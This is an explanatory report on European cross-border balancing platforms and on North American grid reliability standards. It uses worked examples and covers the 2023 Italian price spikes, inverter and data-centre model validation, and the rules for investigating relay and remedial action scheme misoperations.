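Software can also change after the test. ENTSO-E requires a full prequalification after any change with a significant impact on the reserve, such as new governor settings. But the provider is usually the first to judge whether a change is significant. The provider must record which set of control parameters is active during the tests, but ENTSO-E only recommends doing so in normal operation. If an update changes how a battery responds to large disturbances but not to small ones, months of ordinary operating data could look normal.

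## Approving the algorithms that activate reserves across European borders

A power plant or battery that has passed its prequalification tests can sell restoration reserve to its national grid operator. In much of Europe, two algorithms shared by many countries now choose which bids to activate, instead of each operator choosing on its own. PICASSO selects bids for automatic frequency restoration reserve, and MARI selects bids for manually activated reserve. PICASSO makes a new selection every four seconds, so regulators approve its rules rather than its individual decisions.

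### From demands to activations

ARERA's *Report on the formation of imbalance prices* (2024), an inquiry by Italy's energy regulator, describes what happens in each four-second cycle:

1. Each grid operator calculates its demand, which is the automatic reserve it has already activated plus its remaining control error.
2. The algorithm offsets opposite demands. If one country has 100 MW too much power and another is 100 MW short, neither has to activate anything, provided the lines between them have room.
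3. It covers the remaining demand with the cheapest bids on a common list, within the limit of each border.
4. It sends each operator a correction, which the operator adds to its own demand. The national controller then works to deliver the corrected amount.

The algorithm also sets a price for the cycle. Countries share one price unless a border with no spare transmission capacity separates them. If they need more power, the most expensive bid selected sets that price.

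In 2015 most grid operators activated all their reserve providers in proportion, whatever each one charged. PICASSO requires operators to activate the cheapest first. According to a study for ENTSO-E that ARERA cites, this can make frequency recover less well unless operators take other measures. When Terna, Italy's grid operator, joined, it combined slices of every unit's bid into three blocks, so that selecting a block still moved all the units together.

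MARI selects bids in much the same way but normally runs every 15 minutes, with extra runs for urgent needs. It also runs automatically, according to ENTSO-E's *European Balancing Platforms Frequently Asked Questions*. "Manual" refers to the reserve, which a grid operator has to request.

### Two countries, three bids and one border

Suppose country A needs 50 MW more power. Country B has already activated 150 MW of automatic reserve and is still 50 MW short, so its demand is 200 MW. The table shows which bids the algorithm selects if the border can carry 80 MW, and what changes if the border can carry more or B needs more.

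| | Border 80 MW, B needs 200 MW | Border 200 MW, B needs 200 MW | Border 200 MW, B needs 260 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bid 1: 200 MW in A at €60 per MWh | 130 MW | 200 MW | 200 MW |
| Bid 2: 100 MW in B at €90 | 100 MW | 50 MW | 100 MW |
| Bid 3: 50 MW in B at €8,000 | 20 MW | 0 | 10 MW |
| Flow from A to B | 80 MW | 150 MW | 150 MW |
| Price in A | €60 | €90 | €8,000 |
| Price in B | €8,000 | €90 | €8,000 |

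With the small border capacity, A's correction is +80 MW and B's is −80 MW, so A's controller targets 130 MW and B's targets 120 MW. B must use part of the €8,000 bid even though 70 MW of the cheapest bid is still available in A. Because the border capacity is fully used, the high price does not apply in A.

The larger cross-border capacity lowers B's price to €90. But if B then needs another 60 MW, the algorithm, following the same rules, selects 10 MW of the €8,000 bid, which sets the price in both countries, although no provider in A asked for more than €60. If this lasts 15 minutes, the 310 MW selected is worth €620,000, compared with about €7,000 at €90.

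### How ACER approved the rules

The legal basis is Regulation 2017/2195, the EU's guideline on electricity balancing, which took effect in December 2017. It requires the grid operators to set up the platforms and jointly propose the detailed rules. For the PICASSO platform, they consulted the public from 26 April to 29 June 2018 and then submitted a proposal to the national regulators. In July 2019 the regulators asked ACER to decide instead, in a joint paper (Energy Regulators' Forum, 2019). ACER adopted an implementation framework for each platform in January 2020, along with a common method for setting prices.

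Operators now send proposed amendments directly to ACER, which consults the public and can rewrite them. The process takes months. ACER received one set of amendments on 7 February 2024, according to Agence Europe's *ACER will examine proposed changes to improve efficiency*, and decided on it in July. The operators submitted more amendments to both frameworks in December 2025, and ACER (2026) accepted comments on them until 23 February.

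ACER examines what the algorithm should achieve, which constraints it must respect and how it sets prices. ACER's *Implementation framework for the European platform for the exchange of balancing energy* (2025) defines demand and requires the optimisation to respect the border limits. The operators write the code, choose the solver (the software that finds the best combination of bids) and test the result. TransnetBW, a German grid operator, runs PICASSO for all the others, and Amprion, another German operator, runs MARI.

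The guideline requires operators to publish a description of the algorithm's requirements at least a month before they use it, but not the source code. ENTSO-E's *PICASSO Document for Publication* (2022) gives the algorithm's mathematical definitions, its objective functions, and the separate optimisations for selecting bids and setting prices. An outsider can use the document to work through an example like the one above, but not to check that the software gives the same answer.

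The operators can apparently revise this description without a new decision from ACER, as long as it stays within the framework. ENTSO-E's *PICASSO* lists new versions of the description in November 2024 and May 2025, when the July 2024 framework was still in force.

### The price spikes of 2023

Grid operators worried about extreme prices before PICASSO started. ACER had set the price limits at ±€99,999 per MWh in 2020, and providers had already bid close to the much lower national limits. In 2021 the operators asked for lower limits. ACER kept the permanent limits because it considered a reduction contrary to EU electricity law, but it added temporary limits of ±€15,000 per MWh until 2026.

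Terna joined PICASSO on 19 July 2023. From then until the end of October, Italian providers' bids ranged from €0 to €445 per MWh, but ARERA found many prices outside that range.

| | Prices below €0 | Prices above €445 |
|---|---|---|
| Four-second cycles | 42,887 | 3,057 |
| Average price per MWh | −€471 | €3,108 |
| Most extreme price per MWh | −€9,994 | €15,000 |
| Longest unbroken period | 78 minutes | About 3½ minutes |

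These cycles add up to about 51 hours, or 2% of the time Italy was connected. Most of the extreme prices were for downward reserve, which operators use when there is too much power. A plant that reduces its output saves fuel, so it normally pays the operator for the reduction. A negative price means the operator pays the plant instead.

PICASSO's prices also affect companies that sell no reserve, because Italy uses them to calculate the imbalance price, which companies pay or receive for deviating from their schedules. At 21:45 on 7 August 2023, the imbalance price in southern Italy fell to −€3,839 per MWh entirely because of PICASSO. A company that had delivered 1 MWh more than scheduled had to pay €3,839.

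The problem also occurred outside Italy. Across the platform, operators counted 223 incidents between June and October 2023 in which the price exceeded half of the upper limit, and 534 in which it fell below half of the lower limit. They counted all such prices within a quarter of an hour as one incident.

### What caused them

The operators traced the extreme prices to bids in Germany and Austria. For most of the reserve there, prices rose only slightly from one bid to the next, but the last small part was extremely expensive, like bid 3 in the example. Each incident also involved at least one provider whose bids the operators could not do without.

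Those bids matter only when demand is high enough to reach them, and Italy's often was. In 98% of the cycles with a negative price, Terna's demand for downward reserve exceeded the amount it had bought in advance. The excess averaged 307 MW and reached 2,165 MW. The algorithm met it with foreign bids at any price. This was usually possible because Italy normally imports power from Austria, which leaves ample capacity for flows from Italy to Austria.

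Before Italy joined PICASSO, a similar excess would have appeared as a temporary control error, and Terna could have corrected it with slower and cheaper manual reserve. ARERA found that Terna had been buying less automatic reserve for at least three years. That may have been a reasonable way to save money, but it became risky once PICASSO started buying the missing reserve automatically.

The algorithm also doesn't account for how quickly plants can change their output. If B's demand jumps to 260 MW for a single cycle, the algorithm selects the €8,000 bid, but the plant may not have started to respond four seconds later. The operators still settle with each other as if the plant had delivered the power, so its bid can set the price for everyone even if it supplied nothing.

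Even without a software error, an algorithm that followed ACER's rules exactly would still have produced the negative prices. The danger was partly known. The operators had warned about extreme bids and had known since they designed the platform that plants responded slowly. But Italy's reserve purchases were outside the algorithm, so a review of the algorithm's objective, constraints and pricing would not have shown how the two would interact. Simulations with real bids and each new member's actual demand would have been more likely to reveal this.

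The prices above €445 are harder to explain. In about half of these cases, Italy appeared to be in a region where opposite demands cancelled out and the algorithm needed no bids. The published rule then sets the price halfway between the first available upward bid and the first available downward bid. If these are €100 and €40, the price should be €70, not thousands of euros. ARERA could not reconcile the prices with the rule and called for further investigation. Its analysis left out some offsetting with countries that had not yet joined PICASSO, so it does not prove that the software was wrong. But it shows how difficult it is for a regulator that approved only the rules to check whether the software follows them.

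### Italy's suspension and the changes since

ARERA concluded that the spikes did not signal a real shortage, because Terna still had manual reserve available. It asked Terna to leave PICASSO by 15 March 2024, and Terna suspended its participation at 9 am that day, according to ENTSO-E (2024). France's grid operator postponed joining until the operators had reduced the risk of high prices, and joined in April 2025.

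The operators had already proposed several remedies in February 2024, including elastic demand, which lets an operator state the most it will pay for any reserve beyond the amount it is required to plan for. Suppose B has to plan for 150 MW and will pay no more than €500 for anything above that. With the 80 MW border limit and a demand of 200 MW, the algorithm no longer selects the €8,000 bid. B's price falls to €90, and manual reserve has to cover the remaining 20 MW of its shortage. The drawback is a larger control error for a few minutes.

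Another proposal was to take account of the signals that national controllers actually send to plants. When upward demand jumps, the price would be the lower of the price under the old rule and the price of the most expensive bid that any controller has called on. If B's controller has called on only bid 2 by the time the jump ends, the price stays at €90.

In July 2024 ACER (2024) introduced elastic demand and changed both the price calculation and the price limits. The operators had asked for limits of €10,000 until July 2026 and €15,000 after that. In its pricing decision, ACER agreed that the limits must at least lie outside those of the intraday market, where companies trade power shortly before delivery. Otherwise a company might find it cheaper to leave a shortage to the grid operator than to buy the missing power.

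Elastic demand would have prevented many but not all of Italy's negative prices. A country that limits its own demand can still share a price with a neighbour that does not. ARERA therefore also suggested that Terna buy more automatic reserve and let other Italian plants offer their own reserve on the platform.

Italy rejoined on 25 November 2025, after more than 20 months away. Terna had first changed its grid code and held trial sessions with market participants. GME, which runs Italy's electricity markets, announced these steps that August in *Reconnection to aFRR platform* (2025). In March 2026, GME republished the results for the first five weeks because of a correction by Terna (GME's *Results* (2026)).

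### Who takes part in 2026

Both platforms have grown quickly. The figures for economic surplus, the operators' estimate of the total benefit, come from ENTSO-E's *Update on Balancing Platforms* (2024 and 2026).

| | PICASSO | MARI |
|---|---|---|
| Start of operation | June 2022 | October 2022 |
| Economic surplus in 2023 | Over €134 million | €8.5 million |
| Economic surplus in 2025 | Over €464 million | €104 million |
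| Countries that had joined by mid-July 2026 | Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Czech Republic, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, France, Germany, Greece, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Spain | Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Czech Republic, Estonia, France, Germany, Latvia, Lithuania, Netherlands, Portugal, Slovakia, Slovenia, Spain |

Italy was due to join MARI on 25 November 2026 (Cassano, *Mercato elettrico, l'Italia entra in MARI*, 2026). Hungary planned to join both MARI and PICASSO in October. Romania and Croatia have postponed joining PICASSO until 2027, and Greece and Bulgaria exchange reserve only with each other for now (Balkan Green Energy News, *Slovenia ELES joins automated frequency restoration platform PICASSO*, 2026). Switzerland is technically ready, but its grid operator is litigating its participation before the EU's Court of Justice.

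An operator can join a platform without trading on it. According to ENTSO-E's *Manually Activated Reserves Initiative*, Bulgaria's operator was running MARI in "island mode" in February 2026, submitting no bids or demands to the platform.

### When a country disconnects

National controllers keep running without PICASSO, because the platform only corrects their demand. A country that disconnects receives no correction and must meet all its demand from its own bids. In the example with the 80 MW border, A would activate 50 MW instead of 130 MW. B would need 200 MW but has bids for only 150 MW, so the other 50 MW would remain as a control error until its operator activated manual reserve.

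Article 28 of the balancing guideline requires every operator to have a fallback procedure. If the shared activation of reserves fails, operators may depart from the common list of bids, and they must inform market participants as soon as possible.

Short disconnections are not unusual. ARERA's count of cycles implies that Italy was connected about 92% of the time between 19 July and 31 October 2023. The monthly figure was above 90% except in August, when disconnections increased. Italy then ran its automatic reserve without the platform throughout its suspension.

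A wrong correction could be more dangerous than none. If A lost its connection and stopped supplying the extra 80 MW while B continued to subtract 80 MW from its demand, the two countries together would be 80 MW short. Both sides therefore have to drop the correction at the same time.

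## Checking controls whose code the vendor keeps secret

ACER approved PICASSO's rules without reviewing its code, but the grid operators that depend on the platform had written that code themselves. Planners know less about inverter-based resources, the solar, wind and battery plants whose behaviour depends on firmware that the manufacturer writes and usually keeps secret. Planners instead receive a model of the plant, which may be a generic model with settings chosen to resemble the plant or a compiled file that they can run but not read.

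Most of the studies in earlier sections depend on such models. If a simulated solar plant stays connected during a fault but the real one trips, a planner may approve a load shedding programme or a remedial action scheme that is too small.

### What each kind of model can show

Studies of a whole grid normally use positive-sequence simulation, which assumes that the three phases of the alternating current are balanced, describes the voltage only by its size and angle, and advances in steps of a few milliseconds. Electromagnetic-transient (EMT) simulation calculates the waveform on each phase in steps of microseconds. It is far slower, so planners usually use it for only one part of the grid.

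| Model | What the planner can read | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | Equations and settings | How output recovers in the seconds after a fault | Any feature of the maker's controls that the standard equations leave out |
| Vendor-specific, positive-sequence | Settings, but often not the equations | The maker's own control logic and some of its protection | Events on a single phase or within one cycle |
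| Vendor-specific, EMT | Settings, but usually not the code | Trips within a cycle, unbalanced faults and conflicts between fast controls | Cases nobody simulates, and protection the maker left out |

The best EMT models contain the inverter's actual firmware in compiled form. Even these can be wrong about a plant if its owner has changed a setting or installed newer firmware.

### Blue Cut, 2016

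On 16 August 2016, the Blue Cut wildfire caused a series of short circuits on transmission lines in Southern California. Protective relays cleared them correctly, but the grid lost about 1,200 MW of solar generation after one of the short circuits.

About 700 MW of this tripped because inverters measured a frequency below 57 Hz, although the grid's frequency never fell below about 59.87 Hz. A short circuit can suddenly shift the timing of the voltage wave, and an inverter that measures frequency over a very short period can register this shift as a change in frequency. At 60 Hz, the wave should advance 360 degrees in a sixtieth of a second. If a fault sets it back by 20 degrees, it advances only 340 degrees in that time, and the inverter calculates a frequency of 60 × 340 / 360, or about 56.7 Hz. The inverters that tripped had no delay to let them ignore such a brief error.

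Roughly another 450 MW stopped because of momentary cessation, in which an inverter stays connected but supplies no current while the voltage is low. Planners' models generally showed neither problem. The models could have included momentary cessation if planners had known about it, but a positive-sequence model is poorly suited to showing a false frequency measurement that lasts one cycle.

### Odessa, 2021 and 2022

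Two similar events followed near Odessa, Texas. On 9 May 2021, a fault at a gas-fired power station led to the loss of 1,112 MW of solar generation across a wide area. The largest share, 389 MW, tripped because inverters lost track of the timing of the grid's voltage. Overvoltage protection in other inverters tripped 269 MW, and momentary cessation accounted for 153 MW.

On 4 June 2022, the grid lost 1,711 MW of solar and 844 MW of conventional generation after another fault in the area. The total loss of 2,555 MW was close to the 2,750 MW that Texas plans to withstand. The solar losses came mainly from protection against excessive current (459 MW), sudden shifts in the timing of the voltage (385 MW) and overvoltage (295 MW). Some plants tripped in both years.

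The models owners had given ERCOT generally showed the plants staying connected during such faults. Most of the protection that tripped the plants acts within a cycle, so even a carefully adjusted positive-sequence model could have missed the trips. But momentary cessation is slow enough for positive-sequence models to show, so the owners could have supplied better models without EMT simulation.

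### Order 901

FERC responded in October 2023 with Order No. 901, which cited 12 NERC reports on how inverter-based resources had behaved in disturbances. FERC told NERC to submit new standards in three groups, which NERC calls Milestones 2 to 4 because Milestone 1 was its work plan.

| Deadline | Subject | Main standards | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Recorders and behaviour during disturbances | PRC-028, PRC-029, PRC-030 | FERC approved them in 2025 |
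| November 2025 | Model data and validation | MOD-026-2, MOD-032-2, MOD-033-3 | FERC approved them in February |
| November 2026 | Planning and operational studies | Two drafting projects | In August, NERC expected to finish drafting by October |

PRC-028 requires plants to have equipment that records disturbances. PRC-029 requires them to stay connected and keep supporting the grid during specified changes in voltage and frequency. PRC-030 requires plant owners to investigate unexpected changes in output.

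The three MOD standards cover the models. According to FERC, they divide the work as follows:

- **MOD-032-2** has planners specify what data they need and whether they want standard library models, user-defined models or both.
- **MOD-026-2** requires owners to supply a documented positive-sequence model of each plant. Owners of inverter-based resources must also supply an EMT model, with an exception for some older plants.
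- **MOD-033-3** requires planning coordinators to compare the model of their whole area with the real grid at least every 24 months, both in steady operation and during a local disturbance.

In May 2025, while some of these standards were still pending, NERC issued a Level 3 alert, its strongest kind, asking companies to tighten their requirements for inverter models and to check that new plants match them. Companies must report how they are responding to such an alert, but NERC cannot penalise them for ignoring the advice.

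Order 901 calls for all the standards to be in force before 2030. Texas RE reported in August 2026 that NERC's separate project on EMT modelling was on hold. NERC plans to reconsider that project, along with the modelling proposals that Order 901 did not require, under its new process for selecting projects.

### Comparing a model with the real plant

FERC also approved definitions of model verification, which compares the model's structure and settings with the plant's documents, and model validation, which compares simulation results with measurements. A model can pass verification but fail validation if the documents leave out something the plant does.

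Suppose a 200 MW solar plant is at full output when a short circuit lowers the voltage for 0.08 seconds. Validation then has four steps:

1. **Record.** A recorder where the plant connects to the grid stores the voltage, frequency and output. The plant's output falls to zero, stays there for half a second after the fault clears, and takes another two seconds to return to 200 MW. If no fault occurs for a long time, engineers can create a small disturbance instead, for example by switching a capacitor.
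2. **Replay.** An engineer feeds the recorded voltage and frequency into the model. This tests the plant's model alone, without relying on a model of the rest of the grid.
3. **Compare.** The simulated output also falls to zero, but it starts to rise as soon as the fault clears and is back at 200 MW a tenth of a second later.
4. **Correct.** The owner finds out why they differ. If the plant is working as designed, the owner adds the delay and the slower recovery to the model. If the plant should have recovered faster, the owner changes the plant's settings. The engineer then replays a different disturbance, because several combinations of settings might fit the first one.

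In this example, a seemingly small difference means that the real plant fails to deliver 316 megawatt-seconds of energy, compared with 26 in the simulation. If ten such plants respond to the same fault on a 60 Hz grid with 200,000 megawatt-seconds of stored energy, and nothing else responds, frequency falls by about 0.47 Hz. The model would show a fall of only 0.04 Hz.

The engineer can usually see which setting to change in a generic model, but with a compiled model, the owner may have to send the recording to the manufacturer and wait for a new file.

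Validation can only test how the plant responds to disturbances like those on record. At a plant with the Blue Cut problem, a fault that sets the voltage wave back by 10 degrees produces a false frequency reading of 58.3 Hz. The inverters stay connected and the model matches the recorded response, so the engineer has no sign that a 20-degree shift would trip them. An EMT simulation could reveal the trip, but only if the model includes that protection and someone simulates a large enough shift.

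### The argument over secrecy

Manufacturers have reasonable grounds for keeping their control code secret. Inverters from different companies contain similar hardware, so much of the difference between products is in the code. Models are also used by many planners and consultants, who may work with competitors. Published code could help attackers look for weaknesses. A compiled file also prevents users from accidentally changing the logic and blaming the manufacturer for the result.

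Planners reply that they are responsible for the whole grid and need to know why a simulated plant trips. A compiled model file may stop working when the simulation software changes, and it may conflict with files from other manufacturers. A plant can also run for decades, and in that time its manufacturer may stop supporting the model or go out of business.

Manufacturers can meet most of these needs without disclosing their code. Under the existing standard, MOD-032-1, owners who submit a user-written model must include block diagrams, the names and values of its parameters, and a list of its internal variables. At Blue Cut, planners needed to know that the inverters would trip instantly at 57 Hz and how short a period they used to measure frequency, neither of which required seeing the source code. There seems to be little reason for manufacturers to keep such settings from grid planners.

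NERC's standards also bind a plant's owner, not the company that made its inverters. This caused a dispute over MOD-026-2, which exempts an older plant from supplying an EMT model if the manufacturer no longer supports one. Six grid operators, including ERCOT and PJM, objected to the exemption, according to FERC. They argued that it would shift the work to planners, who lack access to the plants, and would give manufacturers less reason to keep supporting their models. They also pointed out that "older" covers any plant that starts operating before the standard takes effect, including some still waiting to connect.

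NERC answered that an owner without the manufacturer's help would have to deduce the plant's behaviour from expensive tests, and that the large disturbances needed for those tests could endanger the grid. Planners could instead use a generic EMT model with settings from similar plants. FERC agreed, but required owners to document that support had ended. The exemption is reasonable for equipment whose manufacturer no longer exists. However, a generic EMT model may omit the feature that makes a particular plant trip, so planners should treat its results with caution.

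### Data centres on 22 July 2026

Planners have a similar problem with some large customers. A data centre typically has a battery system (an uninterruptible power supply) that takes over from the grid when the voltage is abnormal, and backup generators for longer interruptions. The owner chooses the settings to protect the computers, and planners often do not know what those settings are.

At 7:56 am on 22 July 2026, a mechanical failure put a 230 kV line in Northern Virginia out of service, according to PJM's account of the preliminary findings. Data centres switched to backup power. Because the lines were carrying less power, the voltage rose, which caused more data centres to switch. Henry's early estimate in *Large Load Risk* put the total at roughly 3,000 MW, but PJM (2026) gives about 3,800 MW.

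PJM's area control error reached +3,928 MW, and frequency rose to 60.092 Hz, above the eastern grid's upper trigger of 60.054 Hz. PJM met the balancing standard, BAL-001-2, by returning within its limit in nine minutes, when the standard allows 30. The grid's relays had also cleared the fault with no misoperations. The grid still lost almost 4 GW of demand because of equipment that NERC did not regulate.

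Wharton (2026), in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, lists two similar events in PJM's area, on 10 July 2024 and 17 February 2025. In the first, about 1,500 MW of data centres left the grid after a series of faults on one line. POWER Magazine's *Ride-Through* attributes all of that loss to protection on the customers' side. Some of the data centres had power supplies that counted voltage dips and switched to backup after the third within a minute. Wind turbines in South Australia had a similar setting in 2016, which was also missing from the grid operator's models.

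### NERC's 2026 alert

NERC's *Agenda Board of Trustees Meeting* (2026) says that planning studies had failed to predict numerous losses of computational load since 2022. Its board therefore considered a second Level 3 alert on modelling and commissioning, for data centres and other computational loads. NERC had issued the alert by July, when ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP Monthly Update Letter July 2026* (2026) reminded companies about it. The draft sent to the board in April lists seven actions, three of which closely match the checks on inverters.

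The first concerns models. Planners should model a data centre's computers separately from its cooling equipment, because the two respond differently to low voltage. They should also collect the settings that disconnect the load, the voltage and delay at which it reconnects, and details of any on-site generation. NERC recommends modelling the computers with at least PERC1, a generic model that can represent electronic loads that stop drawing power and later reconnect.

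Another action is a commissioning process for new data centres. The transmission line owner should check the model against the finished site and, where possible, test the site at full load and no load. NERC also suggests changing the voltage by at least 10% while the computers are running and recording the current on each phase. This would show how the site responds to a modest disturbance but could miss the settings that matter most. If the test lowers the voltage to 90% of normal, a relay set to 85% will not operate. A single change would also not reveal a power supply that counts dips.

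The alert also asks transmission owners to install fault recorders or get access to existing ones, and to share the data. Companies had until 3 August to report their progress. As with the 2025 alert, they face no penalty for not acting.

### The first mandatory standards

Six days before the July event, FERC issued *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026), an order that gave NERC until 31 December to submit the first standards for computational loads and until 1 March 2027 to submit a plan for the rest. FERC wanted more certainty than NERC's voluntary timetable offered.

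The standards NERC submitted in November cover only sites of at least 50 MW that connect at 100 kV or more. NERC had first suggested thresholds of 20 MW and 60 kV. Brinckman (2026) reports in *NERC Computational Load Standards* that the 50 MW threshold would cover about 86% of the data centre load expected by the end of 2027, compared with about 80% for a 75 MW threshold.

*NERC Computational Load Update* (Meier, 2026) describes the August drafts of the three standards. CLO-001 would require owners to supply data on tripping, ride-through and recovery, and to update it at least every 13 months and after certain changes. CLO-002 covers operating data and communication between the control room and the site. CLO-003 would require recorders at the main transformer and on the owner's circuit breakers.

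CLO-001 requires verification but not validation. An owner would have to document that the model's adjustable settings match the equipment on site, but nobody would have to replay a real disturbance in the model and compare the results. Verification should catch a wrong threshold, but it is less likely to catch a feature the model omits, such as a power supply that counts voltage dips.

NERC's working group on large loads planned to propose standards on validation and event reporting by the end of 2026, though Meier was unsure when drafting would start. The group was also preparing a proposal for a ride-through standard, and according to Henry, its draft recommendations start from rules already developed in Texas. Without waiting for the national standard, PJM asked FERC on 16 November to approve its own requirements for keeping large computational loads connected during disturbances (PJM,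 2026).

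## Investigating and reporting wrong operations

Relays and remedial action schemes sometimes behave in ways that no model predicted. In North America, the equipment's owner then has to work out what went wrong and fix it. PRC-004 covers ordinary protection systems, mainly the relays that isolate short circuits, while PRC-012-2 covers remedial action schemes. An open breaker looks the same whether a relay or a scheme tripped it, so the owner first has to find out what sent the trip command.

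### From an open breaker to a corrective action plan

In a 2011 letter, NERC's president, Gerry Cauley, wrote that nearly all major grid failures, except perhaps those caused by severe weather, involved misoperations of relays or automatic controls. NERC's *Protection System Misoperation Identification and Correction*, the text of PRC-004-6, quotes the letter to explain why the standard exists.

A misoperation is a failure of a protection system to operate as intended. It can take three forms:

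- **Failure to trip.** The relays do not open the breaker when they should.
- **Slow trip.** The relays act so late that the protection of other equipment operates too.
- **Unnecessary trip.** The relays open the breaker because of a fault on other equipment, or when there is no fault at all.

Each form can occur during a short circuit or without one, which makes six categories. NERC judges all the protection of a line or generator together, so it is not a misoperation if one of two duplicate relays fails but the other trips the breaker in time. According to Texas RE, a trip that workers cause while testing or maintaining equipment on site is not a misoperation either. But if a technician leaves a wrong setting behind and it trips a line a month later, that trip is a misoperation.

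The breaker's owner decides first, and has 120 days from the trip to determine whether its own protection equipment caused a misoperation. The same applies if the relays failed and an operator had to open the breaker by hand.

A transmission line may have a different owner at each end. If the breaker's owner cannot rule out a misoperation, and either thinks its own equipment was not responsible or cannot tell, it must notify the other owner within the same 120 days. The other owner then has until 60 days after the notice or 120 days after the trip, whichever is later, so deciding who was responsible can take 180 days.

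Once an owner finds a cause, it has 60 days to write a corrective action plan and to consider whether its other protection systems, including those at other sites, could have the same problem. It can instead declare in writing that a remedy is beyond its control or would not make the grid more reliable. The owner must carry out the plan but sets its own timetable.

The 60 days begin only when the owner identifies a cause, so an owner that never finds one does not have to produce a plan. PRC-004 used to require owners to keep looking for a cause, but NERC retired that requirement in April 2021 after a review meant to make its standards more efficient.

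### Four questions about a remedial action scheme

Under PRC-012-2, the owner must investigate every time a remedial action scheme operates, even if it seems to have worked well, and every time it fails to operate when expected. It has 120 days, unless it agrees a different schedule with the reliability coordinator. NERC requires the investigation to answer four questions:

1. Did events or conditions on the grid appropriately trigger the scheme?
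2. Did the scheme respond as designed?
3. Did it solve the problem it was meant to solve?
4. Did it have any unintended or harmful effect on the grid?

If the answers reveal a deficiency, the owner must report the results to the reliability coordinator and submit a corrective action plan within six full calendar months. The same deadline applies after a failed functional test. The owner must tell the reliability coordinator if the plan changes and when it is complete, but PRC-012-2 does not require the coordinator to approve the plan.

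An owner that answers only three of the questions commits a violation at the second-highest severity level, and one that answers two or fewer at the highest. NERC also gives each requirement a risk rating, which is medium for these requirements. Those in PRC-004 have been rated high since 2015, when FERC told NERC to raise their ratings. The lower rating for remedial action schemes is hard to justify, since a relay usually disconnects one line or generator and a scheme may disconnect several.

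### A false trip at the four-unit station

Suppose each line from the four-unit power station is carrying 600 MW when a loose wire makes a sensor report that the first line has opened. One of the controllers trips three units, and the grid loses 900 MW for no reason. The owner answers the four questions as follows:

1. **Appropriately triggered?** No. Recordings show that both lines were in service throughout.
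2. **Responded as designed?** Not entirely. The controller followed its logic correctly, but the sensor is also part of the scheme, and it gave a false reading.
3. **Effective?** No, because there was no problem to solve.
4. **Any harmful effect?** Yes, the loss of 900 MW.

The fourth answer should also compare what happened with the studies behind the scheme's approval. Those studies predicted that frequency would initially fall at 0.135 Hz per second. If it actually fell at 0.2 Hz per second, the grid had about a third less energy in its spinning machines than the studies assumed. The owner may then have to redo other studies that used the same assumption, even though the assumption had nothing to do with the loose wire.

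If the trip happens on 1 March and the owner uses all the time allowed, it reports the deficiency on 29 June and submits its plan at the end of December. A sensible owner would tighten the wire within days, but PRC-012-2 sets no deadline for the repair and does not require the owner to switch off the faulty part in the meantime.

If the same kind of fault had made the generators' own relays trip the units, PRC-004 would have required the owner to consider whether other sites had the same problem. PRC-012-2 does not require this, even if the owner has installed identical sensors in five other schemes.

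A regional standard for the west used to be stricter. It dated back to two disturbances in July 1996 that began with the same line arcing to a tree and involved misoperations of the same equipment within 24 hours. NERC and WECC's *NERC Petition for PRC-004-WECC-2 Retirement* (2018) describes its rules. Operators had 24 hours to look for apparent misoperations. If a protection system or remedial action scheme had operated falsely, the owner had to take it out of service within 22 hours of identifying the error. If it had failed to operate, it could stay in service as long as the owner repaired or replaced it within 20 days. The distinction was reasonable because equipment that trips by mistake may do so again at any moment, while equipment that fails to trip does no harm until the next fault.

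The standard covered only some western schemes. NERC and WECC asked FERC to retire it because they considered it rigid and thought national standards, including one on tree trimming, had made it redundant. No requirement in PRC-012-2 sets a comparable 22-hour limit.

Repeated misoperations are still a problem for ordinary relays. NERC's *2025 State of Reliability* (2025) reports that they contributed to a 2024 rise in misoperations in the northeast, where some equipment misoperated again before its owner had finished the corrective action plan. ReliabilityFirst's *2025 Misoperation Assessment* (2025) warns that owners tend to switch equipment back on quickly, without a thorough diagnosis, to restore power.

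### Failures that nobody has to report

A remedial action scheme can fail without triggering an investigation. Suppose a faulty flow measurement leaves the four-unit scheme unarmed for an evening at full output, but neither line opens. The scheme has neither operated nor failed to operate when expected, so the owner does not have to answer the four questions.

These near misses could reveal a problem much sooner than actual failures. Suppose a scheme should arm once a day but fails 1 time in 50, and a line opens three times a year when the scheme should be armed. The scheme will fail to arm about seven times a year, but it will fail during a real event only about once in 17 years. An owner that logs every arming failure could find the fault within months.

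The reliability coordinator also sees only the investigations in which the owner found a deficiency. If it hears of two bad operations, it cannot tell whether the scheme operated twice that year or forty times. It cannot dispute an owner's mistaken finding that there was no deficiency unless it asks for the analysis or takes part in it.

### The national misoperation rate

Owners of ordinary protection systems must report the systems' operations and misoperations every quarter to a NERC database called MIDAS. They must do so under a data request made through NERC's rules of procedure, rather than under PRC-004. The misoperation rate is the number of misoperations divided by the total number of operations.

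The table shows rates calculated from NERC's counts for 2020 and 2024. The last column adds newer figures from the *2026 Regional Summer Assessment* (2026) by MRO, the regional entity for the Midwest and central Canada; Texas RE's *2025 Assessment of Reliability Performance*; and WECC's *Reliability and Security Indicator Dashboard* (2026).

| Region | 2020 | 2024 | Newer figure |
|---|---|---|---|
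| All regions | 6.4% | 5.6% | – |
| Midwest and central Canada (MRO) | 8.4% | 6.1% | 6.3% in 2025 |
| Northeast (NPCC) | 7.4% | 12.3% | – |
| Great Lakes and mid-Atlantic (ReliabilityFirst) | 10.9% | 7.3% | – |
| Southeast (SERC) | 4.8% | 4.4% | – |
| Texas (Texas RE) | 6.0% | 4.3% | 6.0% in 2025 |
| West (WECC) | 4.7% | 4.5% | 4.3% in the last quarter of 2025 |

The 1,085 misoperations in 2024 were the fewest in five years. Misoperations as a share of all operations fell from 6.3% in 2023 to 5.6% in 2024. Most of that improvement came from an 8% rise in total operations, since the number of misoperations fell by only 3%. The rate can therefore change for reasons unrelated to the quality of the relays. For example, storms cause more faults, and most relays handle them correctly, so a stormy year can lower the rate.

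In the northeast, by contrast, operations fell by 11% in 2024 while misoperations rose by 32%. About half of the misoperations there occur without a fault and therefore do not depend on the number of storms. Besides the repeated misoperations, NERC attributes the increase to flooding, more misoperations at power stations and one company's change to its reporting criteria.

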